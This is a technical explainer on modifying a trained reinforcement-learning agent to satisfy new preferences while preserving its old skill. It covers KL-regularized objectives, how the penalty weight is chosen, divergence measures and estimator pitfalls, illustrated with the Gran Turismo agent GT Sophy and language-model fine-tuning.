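# Balancing fidelity to an existing policy against new user preferences when modifying a trained agent

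## What is being kept and what is being changed when a trained agent is modified?

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions, such as a robot's controller, a chatbot, or a program that drives a simulated car. Engineers train an agent for one job and often learn afterwards that it must also meet a requirement that the training did not cover, or did not cover strictly enough. Further training on the requirement can damage the agent's existing skill. The aim of balancing fidelity against new preferences is to meet the requirement with as little damage as possible to what the agent already does well.

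*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of GT Sophy 1.0, a racing agent for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport that beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in a head-to-head competition. Sophy can keep a car stable on the game's simulated grass, so it takes aggressive lines that leave the track. On a real circuit that would be dangerous, because the grip of grass and tires changes over time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, therefore tried to keep Sophy on the course without making it slow. They largely succeeded, though each lap took five to six seconds longer.

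Sophy's training already penalized leaving the course, hitting walls, sliding the tires and several kinds of collision. With the weights its developers chose, the agent evidently still gained more than it lost by cutting across the grass. The definition of leaving the course also varies between agents. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a penalty in the baseline Sophy agent for time with any tire off the course. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a later agent that is penalized only for time with at least three tires outside the limits. So a "new" preference may concern something the training already covered, but with a different weight or definition from the one the user has in mind.

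The requirement is also useless on its own. A car can stay off the grass by never leaving the starting grid, and Wang, Li and colleagues point out that standing still is a local optimum for a planner with no other goal. Any method therefore has to keep the old goal along with the new one.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The state *s* is the information on which the agent acts at a given moment, such as the car's speed and the shape of the road ahead. The action *a* is what it does next, such as a steering angle. The policy is the rule that connects them, and it gives each action a probability:

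π(a | s) = probability of action a in state s

(For continuous quantities like steering angles, this is a probability density.) After each action, the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward r(s, a), a number that scores the step. States, actions, transition probabilities and reward together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

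An agent should care about more than the next step, so reinforcement learning (training by reward) works with the return, the sum of present and future rewards, in which later rewards count for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favors getting rewards sooner. It also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. The racing interface in the Sophy experiments runs at ten decisions a second, and at that rate γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

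The value function is the expected return from a state under a given policy. The Q-function is the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards:

V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

Q(s, a) = E[G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a]

In Sophy, the Q-function and the policy were separate neural networks. *Fast and Daring Wins the Race* describes how the Q-function learned to predict the future reward of an action, while the policy learned to choose the actions with the highest predicted reward. The policy network is enough to race, but a person who receives only that network does not have the Q-function.

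Much of the theory of modifying policies assumes a particular kind of policy. A maximum-entropy policy maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness:

maximize E Σ_t [ r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ], where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets how much the bonus counts. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give the solution in closed form:

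π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ), with V(s) = α log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a) / α )

Here Q and V are "soft" versions of the functions above, which means they count future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. If there are two actions with soft Q-values of 2 and 1, the policy chooses the better one 73 percent of the time when α = 1 and more than 99.99 percent of the time when α = 0.1. As α shrinks to zero, the policy becomes an ordinary maximizer. The gap between the two values equals α times the log-ratio of the two probabilities, so a maximum-entropy policy carries information about how much better one action is than another, even for someone who has never seen the Q-function.

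Maximum-entropy policies are a practical starting point because they try to learn all of the ways to do a task, as Haarnoja and colleagues put it, while an ordinary maximizer learns only one best way. If a new rule forbids the fastest line through a corner, a policy that also gave some probability to the second-fastest line has that line to fall back on.

The last definition compares two policies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy π̂ from an old policy π in a state is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, with actions drawn from the new policy:

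KL(π̂ ‖ π) = Σ_a π̂(a | s) log( π̂(a | s) / π(a | s) )

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree. Suppose that at one corner the old policy cuts across the grass with probability 0.9 and stays on the road with probability 0.1, while the new one does each half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.51, but the divergence of the old from the new is 0.37, so the direction of the comparison matters. KL divergence is one of several measures in use.

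### The policy customization problem

Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, gave the problem its name and its standard form. A trained policy, here called the reference policy, already solves a basic task with reward r. The user supplies an add-on reward r_R that scores the new requirement. Policy customization is the search for a policy that solves the same MDP with a new reward:

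r_new(s, a) = ω r(s, a) + r_R(s, a)

The weight ω sets how much a unit of the basic reward counts relative to a unit of the add-on reward. The resulting policy is called the customized policy. For Sophy, the add-on reward was zero while the car stayed within a set distance of the course's center, with the limit taken from the map. Beyond that limit, it was a very large penalty that grew with the excess distance.

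States, actions and transition probabilities stay the same. The definition covers changes in what people want from the agent, not changes in the world or in the agent's body, though users can sometimes express such changes as preferences. In one simulated-robot test, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues treat a broken motor as a penalty on the angle of the joint it drives.

The formula includes ω r, but the person customizing the agent may not know r. If they did, they could train a new agent from scratch on the combined reward. That would take a lot of computation, which they would have to repeat for every new requirement. It would also discard the existing policy, which for an agent like Sophy took a great deal of work to develop. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* lists a "complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault" as part of Sophy's baseline reward.

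Fine-tuning, meaning further training from the existing network, starts from the old policy but usually seeks the highest return on the new task, and the old skill matters insofar as it helps. Many fine-tuning methods add a KL penalty that discourages departures from the reference policy. Li and colleagues object that this penalty is a heuristic, whereas customization makes performance on the basic task part of the objective. The two approaches can overlap, however. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning with a KL penalty optimizes the plain sum r + r_R if the reference policy is an optimal maximum-entropy policy and the entropy weights match. The approaches therefore differ mostly in what one is trying to keep, and only sometimes in the algorithm.

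### What the modifier has to work with

When a policy's reward is unavailable, it is often because no one ever specified one. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recorded demonstrations, for instance by human drivers, and people use it when they cannot write down a reward for the behavior they want, such as good driving. One can try to infer the reward from the demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning), but practical algorithms have to learn a reward and a policy together, which Li and colleagues describe as hard to do well in some environments. Their method avoids having to infer the reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), which builds on their method, also notes that the reference policy may come from imitation and that neither its reward nor its Q-function has to be known.

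In other cases, someone else has the missing piece. Wang, Li and colleagues received only Sophy's policy network, so they could not test a method that needed its value function. Some training algorithms don't produce a value function at all. A company may also publish a model's weights but keep the training data private because they are valuable, confidential or under someone else's copyright.

Even a modifier who can only observe the agent's actions can make use of them. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) describes residual reinforcement learning, in which the executed action is the sum of the old controller's action and a learned correction. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes this method for a robot policy whose network outputs an action but no likelihood, which also shows that access to the weights does not guarantee access to probabilities.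 *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues that good actions may lie too far from the old policy's proposal for a small correction to reach, so it uses a small network that takes the proposal as input and outputs a complete new action.

| What the modifier has | What it makes possible | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action samples | Copying the agent, correcting its actions, recording data about the environment | No direct score for actions the agent did not take |
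| Action probabilities | Scoring any action by how likely the reference policy was to take it; computing KL divergence; customizing without the basic reward | Unreliable in situations the reference policy rarely met |
| Weights | Further training of the network itself; inspection of its internals | Further training can erase old abilities |
| Training data | Rehearsing old examples while learning new ones | Demonstrations show what to do without saying what it was for |
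| Basic reward | Training or planning on the combined reward; measuring old performance directly | Training is costly, and short-range planning misses later consequences |
| Value function | Judging consequences beyond the range of a plan | It values the old task, and the new reward changes the values |
| Dynamics model (predicts the next state) | Planning while the agent runs, without retraining it | Prediction errors accumulate over a long plan |

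Some rows can substitute for others. Wang, Li and colleagues had no dynamics model for the racing game, so they trained one on laps driven by Sophy, with noise added to cover more than Sophy's usual lines. Similarly, an imitation policy trained on samples of behavior can supply approximate probabilities.

More access does not guarantee a better result either. In all four simulated-robot tasks, a planner that used the reference policy's log-probabilities earned a higher average total reward than planners that had the basic reward, with or without a value function. The log-probabilities reflect consequences far beyond the few steps the planner looked ahead.

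### Three things that fidelity can mean

"Staying faithful to the original" can mean that the new policy gives nearly the same probabilities to the same actions, that it does the basic task as well as before, or that it behaves in the same style.

Similarity of action probabilities is the easiest kind to compute, because it requires only both policies' probabilities and a collection of states. But it does not account for what the agent is for. A driver whose choices match Sophy's at every moment except the braking point of one hairpin is very close to Sophy on average but crashes into the wall. After an experiment in which a KL-based method failed to learn a parking task, Li and colleagues note that closeness in probability does not imply behavior that accomplishes the task.

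If the aim is to keep performance on the basic task, the actions can change freely, since two racing lines can give the same lap time. The customized policy can even perform better than the reference. When Li and colleagues customized a mediocre imitation policy for parking, it parked successfully more often. Measuring performance requires the basic reward or a reasonable proxy. Sophy's reward was a complicated mixture, so the experimenters used lap time instead, and counted off-course steps to check the new requirement.

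Style is harder to define. It covers whatever makes a driver seem human or a writer recognizable, and it need not show in any score. Researchers easily substitute performance for style. Li and colleagues motivate customization by the wish to preserve an "imitative nature", such as human-like driving, but test for it with basic reward and success rate. They explicitly take keeping a policy's characteristics to mean keeping its level of performance. That seems fine for balancing a pole, but it isn't for human-like driving, because a car can arrive safely and on time without driving like a person.

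Keeping action probabilities similar protects performance if the reference policy is a good maximum-entropy policy for the basic task. Its probabilities then encode the soft Q-values, so an action it makes unlikely is one that would hurt performance. *Residual Policy Gradient* notes that a real reference policy may be neither maximum-entropy nor optimal, and to that extent its probabilities also preserve its mistakes. With imitation policies, the probabilities may be the only available record of style, because they reflect what the demonstrators did, including habits that no reward function would capture. A user who customizes a human-like driver wants to keep that style. With Sophy, the aim is to keep the speed and change the style, or at least the tendency to drive on grass.

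## How is the trade-off between old behavior and new preferences written down?

The standard objective treats fidelity as similarity of action probabilities. It scores a candidate policy by the add-on reward it earns on average, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single decision, leaving the state out of the notation:

maximize J(π̂) = Σ_a π̂(a) r_R(a) − β KL(π̂ ‖ π)

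The positive weight β is the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of KL divergence, where a nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. A single decision can be a steering angle at one instant or, for a language model, a whole answer to a prompt. For a sequence of decisions, each action's long-term value replaces its immediate reward, but the solution has the same form.

### The solution for one decision

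Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π̂) = −β Σ_a π̂(a) [ log( π̂(a) / π(a) ) − r_R(a)/β ]

= −β Σ_a π̂(a) log( π̂(a) / [ π(a) exp(r_R(a)/β) ] )

The expression in the last square brackets looks like a policy, except that its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z = Σ_a π(a) exp(r_R(a)/β), turns it into one:

π*(a) = π(a) exp( r_R(a)/β ) / Z

Replacing the bracket with Z π*(a) then gives

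J(π̂) = β log Z − β KL(π̂ ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second term is zero when π̂ equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only best policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form, which also shows that any other policy falls short of π* by β times its divergence from π*.

The new policy is the old one with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the add-on reward, so two actions with the same add-on reward keep their old ratio. For example, if a driver took the inside line twice as often as the middle line, and both lines earn the same add-on reward because they stay on the road, the customized driver still takes the inside line twice as often. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces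 Output Diversity* and test it in a toy problem with 100 actions, where two separate groups of actions earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning kept both groups in use at any positive KL weight.

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the modified policy must too, however large the action's reward, because using the action would make the divergence infinite. For example, if the reference policy never brakes before a corner, no value of β will produce a policy that does.

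Only differences in reward matter, and only relative to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. At the corner where the old policy cuts across the grass nine times out of ten, reducing that to one time in a hundred requires a grass penalty of about 6.8β (ln 9 + ln 99).

### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their add-on rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the user most prefers the action the agent takes least often. At β = 1 the exponential factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.98, gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37.

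| β | Probabilities | Expected add-on reward | KL divergence from the reference (nats) | Extra reward per extra nat, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference itself) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0.19, 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.35 |

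Each additional nat of KL divergence from the reference policy raises the reward by less than the one before. Close to the reference, a small shift of probability raises the reward in proportion to its size, while the divergence grows only with its square, so the first improvements add almost no divergence. Further out, the agent has already made the changes that add little divergence, and it can gain more reward only by eliminating actions that the reference policy took often.

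At any point on this curve, the reward gained per unit of added divergence equals β. If a little more divergence raised reward at a higher rate than β, the policy would not yet be the best one for that β. The last column is consistent with this, with an average rate of 1.3 between β = 2 and β = 1 and 0.69 between β = 1 and β = 0.5.

In practice, training can fall short of the curve. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a small version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Because they knew the reward, they could estimate the best attainable trade-off by sampling continuations from the original model and reweighting them with the exponential factor. After two million training continuations, their policies were still well below that estimate, though longer training closed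 most of the gap. The text also became less natural as the reward rose.

### Separate weights for fidelity and randomness

The KL penalty combines two terms:

−β KL(π̂ ‖ π) = β Σ_a π̂(a) log π(a) + β H(π̂)

The first term favors actions to which the reference policy gives a high probability. The second is the entropy bonus of a maximum-entropy policy. Nothing forces them to have the same weight. With a fidelity weight ω′ on the first and an entropy weight α̂ on the second, the objective becomes

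maximize Σ_a π̂(a) r_R(a) + ω′ Σ_a π̂(a) log π(a) + α̂ H(π̂)

and the same steps as before lead to

π̂(a) ∝ π(a)^(ω′/α̂) exp( r_R(a)/α̂ )

where ∝ means "equal after dividing by the sum". When ω′ = α̂ = β, the exponent is 1 and the earlier solution returns.

Setting ω′ = 2 and α̂ = 1 in the example squares the reference probabilities to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Multiplying by the exponential factors and normalizing gives about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The expected add-on reward is 0.38, slightly below the reference's 0.40 even though the objective includes that reward, because squaring shifts probability toward the option the reference already favors. Without the add-on reward, these weights would give 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the reward offsets most, but not all, of that shift. The result is this close to the reference (0.005 nats) only because of the numbers used in the example.

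Raising the fidelity weight above the entropy weight therefore concentrates the new policy on the old one's most common actions, rather than bringing it closer to the old policy. That may suit someone who regards the rarer actions as mistakes, such as the wobbles of an imitation policy, but it is wrong for someone who wants to keep a varied style.

*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang et al.) separates the weights because the reference policy's original entropy weight may be unknown and the new policy need not be equally random.

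In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose giving entropy more weight than fidelity when training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one answer and 20 percent the other, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The standard way of learning a reward from such choices makes the difference in reward log 4, or about 1.4. At β = 0.1, this difference becomes an exponent of 13.9, and the best policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. Raising β would make the split less extreme but would also tie the model more tightly to the reference. Raising only the entropy weight avoids that side effect. An entropy weight of α̂ = 1 would reproduce the 80–20 split, but Slocum and colleagues got their best results somewhere between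 that and the usual equal weights, because quality declined when the model became too random.

### A penalty or a limit

A user may prefer to cap the divergence instead of pricing it:

maximize Σ_a π̂(a) r_R(a) subject to KL(π̂ ‖ π) ≤ ε

The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract the excess over the limit, times a multiplier:

Σ_a π̂(a) r_R(a) − β ( KL(π̂ ‖ π) − ε )

For any fixed multiplier β, the term βε is constant, so this is the penalized objective again and has the same exponential solution. The remaining step is to find the β that makes the divergence equal ε. In the example, a limit of 0.34 nats corresponds to β = 1 and a limit of 1.21 nats to β = 0.5. Above 2.30 nats, the agent can take the third action every time without reaching the limit, so the limit no longer binds and the multiplier is zero.

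A fixed penalty and a fixed limit respond differently when the reward changes. Suppose the add-on rewards are 0, 2 and 4 instead of 0, 1 and 2. With a fixed penalty of β = 1, the divergence rises from 0.34 to 1.21 nats, whereas with a fixed limit of 0.34 nats, the policy stays the same and the multiplier rises to 2. A limit is thus safer when the reward's scale is uncertain, but it also lets the agent move as far from the reference as the limit permits for a trivial gain. If the rewards were 0, 0.01 and 0.02, a penalty of β = 1 would leave the reference almost unchanged, while the limit would allow as much change as before.

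With many states, the user must also decide whether to limit the average divergence across states or the divergence in each one. A limit on the average lets the agent change its behavior a lot at one hairpin turn and not at all elsewhere. A limit in every state rules out that large change, even if the new requirement matters only at the hairpin.

### From passive dynamics to trained models

The formula predates attempts to preserve a trained agent's skill. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), Todorov was looking for control problems that computers could solve easily. He started with an uncontrolled system's probabilities of moving between states. A controller could change these probabilities at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the uncontrolled ones. The best controlled probabilities are the uncontrolled ones times exp(−v), where v is the expected future cost of the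 next state. Solving for z = exp(−v) instead of v turns the problem into a set of linear equations.

The reference in this work was not worth preserving. For instance, to find shortest paths through a graph, Todorov used a random walk as the reference and added a fixed penalty for each step before the destination. With a penalty of 50 per step, the rounded estimates of path length matched the true values because the step penalty was much larger than the KL penalty. With a penalty of 1, the rounded estimates were too large.

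Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, moved the penalty from state transitions to actions. Their method, G-learning, penalizes divergence from a "prior policy", and its solution is the exponential formula above with costs in place of rewards. The aim was to stop an agent from committing early to actions that merely look good because of noise. Fox and colleagues used a uniform prior in their experiments and let the penalty fade as the agent gathered data, so the reference was a temporary support. They did note that a prior could hold real knowledge, for example a low probability of walking into walls, and that a wrong prior could hinder learning. (Their β multiplies the cost, so a large β there means a large departure from the prior, the reverse of the convention here. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability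 of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, also write the weight as 1/β.)

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques and colleagues used a trained model as the reference. They first trained a sequence model on data, then trained a second one to earn rewards while staying close to the first. In their music experiments, the rewards came from music theory. They maximized E[r]/c − KL, which is the standard objective with c as β. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to language models in 2019, with β as a free parameter.

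Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalty with rewards learned from human judgments, for three reasons. It serves as an entropy bonus. It also keeps the policy in the range where the learned reward is valid, since a reward model trained on ordinary text can give high scores to strange text. In the story experiments, it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Only the third reason concerns preserving an old skill. The β needed to guard against a faulty reward model may be higher or lower than the β needed to preserve that skill.

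### How people choose the weight

No formula gives the right β, so practitioners mostly try several values. Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for language models. These values carry over between projects only if the rewards have a similar scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs, and used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts.

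β can be set too high or too low. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a high β keeps the model close to the original, which is less well aligned with human preferences. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting β values from 0.2 to 0.4, which discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model. Its experimenters had seen larger divergences occur with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

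Even a fixed β does not fix the outcome. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they chose a target divergence instead and let a controller adjust β during training:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

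If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent. At that pace β doubles in about 35 updates, so the controller reacts slowly and does not overshoot much. The controller in effect limits divergence, with β as the multiplier, but it also pushes the policy further from the old one when the divergence is below the target. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. A divergence of 10 nats means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as likely under the new model as under the old.

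Two methods from 2025 let the weight vary within a training run. One of them, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), weights the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) by how certain the original model was there. The penalty stays strong where the original model was confident and weakens where it was unsure, so that the new model can explore. This worked better than a uniform penalty on addition problems, including ones with more digits than in training, but it does not help where the original model is confident and wrong.

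*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each training example in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The method uses the fact that, in the closed-form solution, the best policy for one β and the reference policy together determine the best policy for every other β. Squaring the new policy's probabilities, dividing by the reference's and normalizing gives the best policy for half the β. Doing this to the β = 1 row of the table gives 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71, the β = 0.5 row. For a language model that works token by token, the result is only an estimate, but it needs no extra computation because training already produces both models' outputs.

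The choice of reference policy can matter more than the penalty's weight. In large-scale language model training, slightly outdated copies of the model often generate the text the current copy learns from. Zhang's 2026 method measures the KL penalty from the copy that generated the data rather than from the original model, so the penalty limits the size of each update but not the total drift. In the three-action example, one update at β = 1 moves the policy 0.34 nats, and a second, measured from the result of the first, moves it another 0.27 nats. The result is the same policy as in the β = 0.5 row. It is 1.21 nats from the original, about twice the sum of the two steps. With enough further updates, the policy would choose the third action almost every time.

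Some developers omit the penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues observe that the model usually stays close to its starting point anyway, because training begins there and rarely runs to convergence. The number of training steps then limits how far the model moves, as β otherwise would, but nobody has specified which behavior to preserve.

### What the weight cannot settle

Every row of the table is optimal for some β. Choosing a row requires judging how much old performance to give up for the new preference. β is a poor way to express that judgment because it sets the penalty per nat of divergence from the old policy, not per unit of lost performance.

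Suppose the three actions are three lines through a corner, and the third keeps farthest from the grass. At β = 1 the agent takes that line 37 percent of the time, up from 10 percent. If the line is a tenth of a second slower than the others, the average cost is about three hundredths of a second. If it puts the car into the wall at the next bend, the agent now crashes on more than a third of its laps. The KL divergence is 0.34 nats in both cases. (A good maximum-entropy policy would rarely have taken the crashing line in the first place.)

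Measuring the old performance separately for several values of β at least lets the user see the available trade-offs. GT Sophy's extra five or six seconds per lap could be acceptable if the car stays on the road, or could make it hopelessly slow in a race. People who know the car's purpose have to decide.

Setting the entropy weight involves a similar implicit judgment. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed with each other 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Under the same objective, a sharp policy that follows the majority removes noise if the disagreement is error, but overrides a minority if it reflects real differences in taste.

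A user with a firm requirement, such as losing no more than two seconds per lap, can write it as a limit on how far old performance may drop, using a multiplier to set the weight between old behavior and new preferences during training. This requires measuring old performance during training, which may not be possible for someone who has only the agent's policy.

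## How is distance from the original behavior measured?

A user who cannot measure the old performance has to judge a new policy by its distance from the reference policy. Which of two policies has changed more can depend on the distance measure used, including the direction of KL divergence.

### The same change under four measures

Suppose three lines lead through a corner: an inside line, a middle line and a line across the grass. The reference policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. Policy A always takes the inside line. Policy B takes the three lines with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

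| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Further from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(new ‖ reference) | 0.69 | 1.18 | B |
| KL(reference ‖ new) | Infinite | 0.46 | A |
| Total variation | 0.50 | 0.39 | A |
| Chi-squared(new ‖ reference) | 1.0 | 15.4 | B |

KL(new ‖ reference) averages the log-ratio over the actions that the new policy takes, so it grows when the new policy often does something that the reference rarely did. Policy B crosses the grass forty times as often as the reference, which alone contributes 0.4 × ln 40, or about 1.48 nats. Policy A no longer takes the middle line, but actions it never takes add nothing to the average, so its total is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

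KL(reference ‖ new) averages over the actions the reference takes, so it grows when the new policy drops something the reference often did. It is infinite for policy A because the middle line is gone. For policy B, the extra grass driving contributes −0.04, and the total rises only because the other two lines lost probability. The first direction is therefore more useful to someone worried about policy B's driving on the grass, and the second to someone who wants a varied opponent and is worried about policy A's missing line.

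Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(π̂, π) = ½ Σ_a | π̂(a) − π(a) |

Total variation lies between 0 and 1. For any score that runs from 0 to 1, the two policies' average scores differ by at most the total variation. Its weakness is that it measures differences in probability rather than ratios, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.4 counts the same as a rise from 0.3 to 0.69, although only the first makes a rare action common.

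Chi-squared divergence goes the other way and averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π̂ ‖ π) = Σ_a π̂(a)² / π(a) − 1

The grass line alone adds 0.4² / 0.01 = 16 to the sum for policy B. So a large chi-squared value is a strong sign that the new policy does things the reference almost never did.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but the reverse is not true. Total variation is at most √(KL/2), whichever direction KL is computed in, so a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a total variation of no more than 0.1. But a policy that gives probability 0.001 to an action the reference never takes can have a total variation of only 0.001 and an infinite KL(new ‖ reference).

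### Adding up the steps of an episode

An agent makes many decisions, so the user must also choose which states to include and how to combine them. KL divergence has a convenient property here. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the starting state's probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. The two policies share everything but the action probabilities, so the rest cancels in the ratio:

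log [ p̂(trajectory) / p(trajectory) ] = Σ_t log [ π̂(a_t | s_t) / π(a_t | s_t) ]

Averaging over trajectories of the new policy gives

KL(p̂ ‖ p) = E_π̂ Σ_t KL( π̂(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t) )

The divergence between whole episodes is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) applies this identity to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. Without discounting, treating a complete answer as one action gives the same penalty as treating each token as an action.

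Divergence adds up across decisions, so a total means little without the length of the episode. A racing agent that makes ten decisions per second and differs from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per decision accumulates 9 nats over a 90-second lap.

KL(new ‖ reference) is summed over states that the new policy visits, and KL(reference ‖ new) over states that the reference visits. This choice of states can matter more than the direction of the divergence. Suppose a customized driver leaves a familiar road at one junction and then drives erratically on a road the reference never took. Recordings of the reference contain the junction but not the other road, so the divergence measured on them is small. Data from the new driver would include the erratic driving, but the reference's probabilities may be unreliable on that road, and the user has to collect new data every time the policy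 changes.

For language models, Zhang's method calculates KL(older copy ‖ current copy) on the older copy's text, so the current copy doesn't have to generate any. The full calculation requires the probability of every possible next token. An approximation that takes less compute keeps the most likely tokens and merges the rest. Zhang proves that it underestimates the full divergence by exactly the divergence inside the merged group, which can be most of the total. In the driving example, the middle line and the grass have a combined probability of 0.5 under the reference policy and 0.7 under policy B, so merging them makes KL(reference ‖ new) appear to be 0.09 instead of 0.46.

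### Estimating KL divergence from samples

No one can list all the answers a language model might give, so developers estimate the divergence from answers that the model actually produces. Three estimators are common. For an answer *y* drawn from the new policy, with u = π(y) / π̂(y):

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The values for policy B show how they behave:

| Line drawn from policy B | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
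|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.3 | −0.51 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.3 | −0.49 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Grass | 0.4 | 3.69 | 6.80 | 2.71 |
| Average | | 1.18 | 2.80 | 1.18 |

Both k1 and k3 average 1.18, the correct value. But k1 is negative on 60 percent of the draws, although a true divergence is never negative, and its standard deviation is 2.1, compared with 1.3 for k3. The average of k2 is far too high here because k2 is accurate only when the policies are close.

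k3 works well only if the new policy still takes every action that the reference takes. Policy A never draws the middle line, so k3 equals 0.19 on every draw, while the true divergence is 0.69. A neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect, and k3 stays too low until a rare draw produces an enormous value.

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. The gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

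∇ E_π̂[k] = E_π̂[ ∇k ] + E_π̂[ k ∇log π̂ ]

The first part reflects how the value of each sample changes, and the second reflects how the policy's choice of samples changes. The software computes only the first part when developers put an estimator directly in the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), and only the second when they subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what this does to each estimator in the loss:

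- With k1, the first part is E_π̂[∇log π̂], which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The penalty has no systematic effect and only adds noise.
- With k2, the first part is E_π̂[k1 ∇log π̂], which is the correct gradient of KL(new ‖ reference), even though k2 has the wrong value.
- With k3, the first part is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ new), the opposite direction from the intended one.

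*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) contains the same three results. The last one affects many projects because GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, puts k3 in the loss.

For a single decision, the penalty that k3 produces in the loss has its own best policy:

π̂(a) = β π(a) / ( λ − r_R(a) )

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier three-action example at β = 1, the intended solution was 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The solution under k3 is about 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51, with a KL(new ‖ reference) of 0.56 nats instead of 0.34. At β = 0.1 the gap is dramatic. The intended penalty leaves the first action a probability of about one in 70 million, and the accidental one leaves it 3.5 percent. A developer who wants to preserve variety may even prefer the accident, but it is a different objective with a different meaning of β.

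When a model generates text, each token changes the states in which the model chooses later tokens. Tang and Munos show that penalties calculated separately for each token in the loss leave out this effect, so they give at best part of the gradient for the whole answer.

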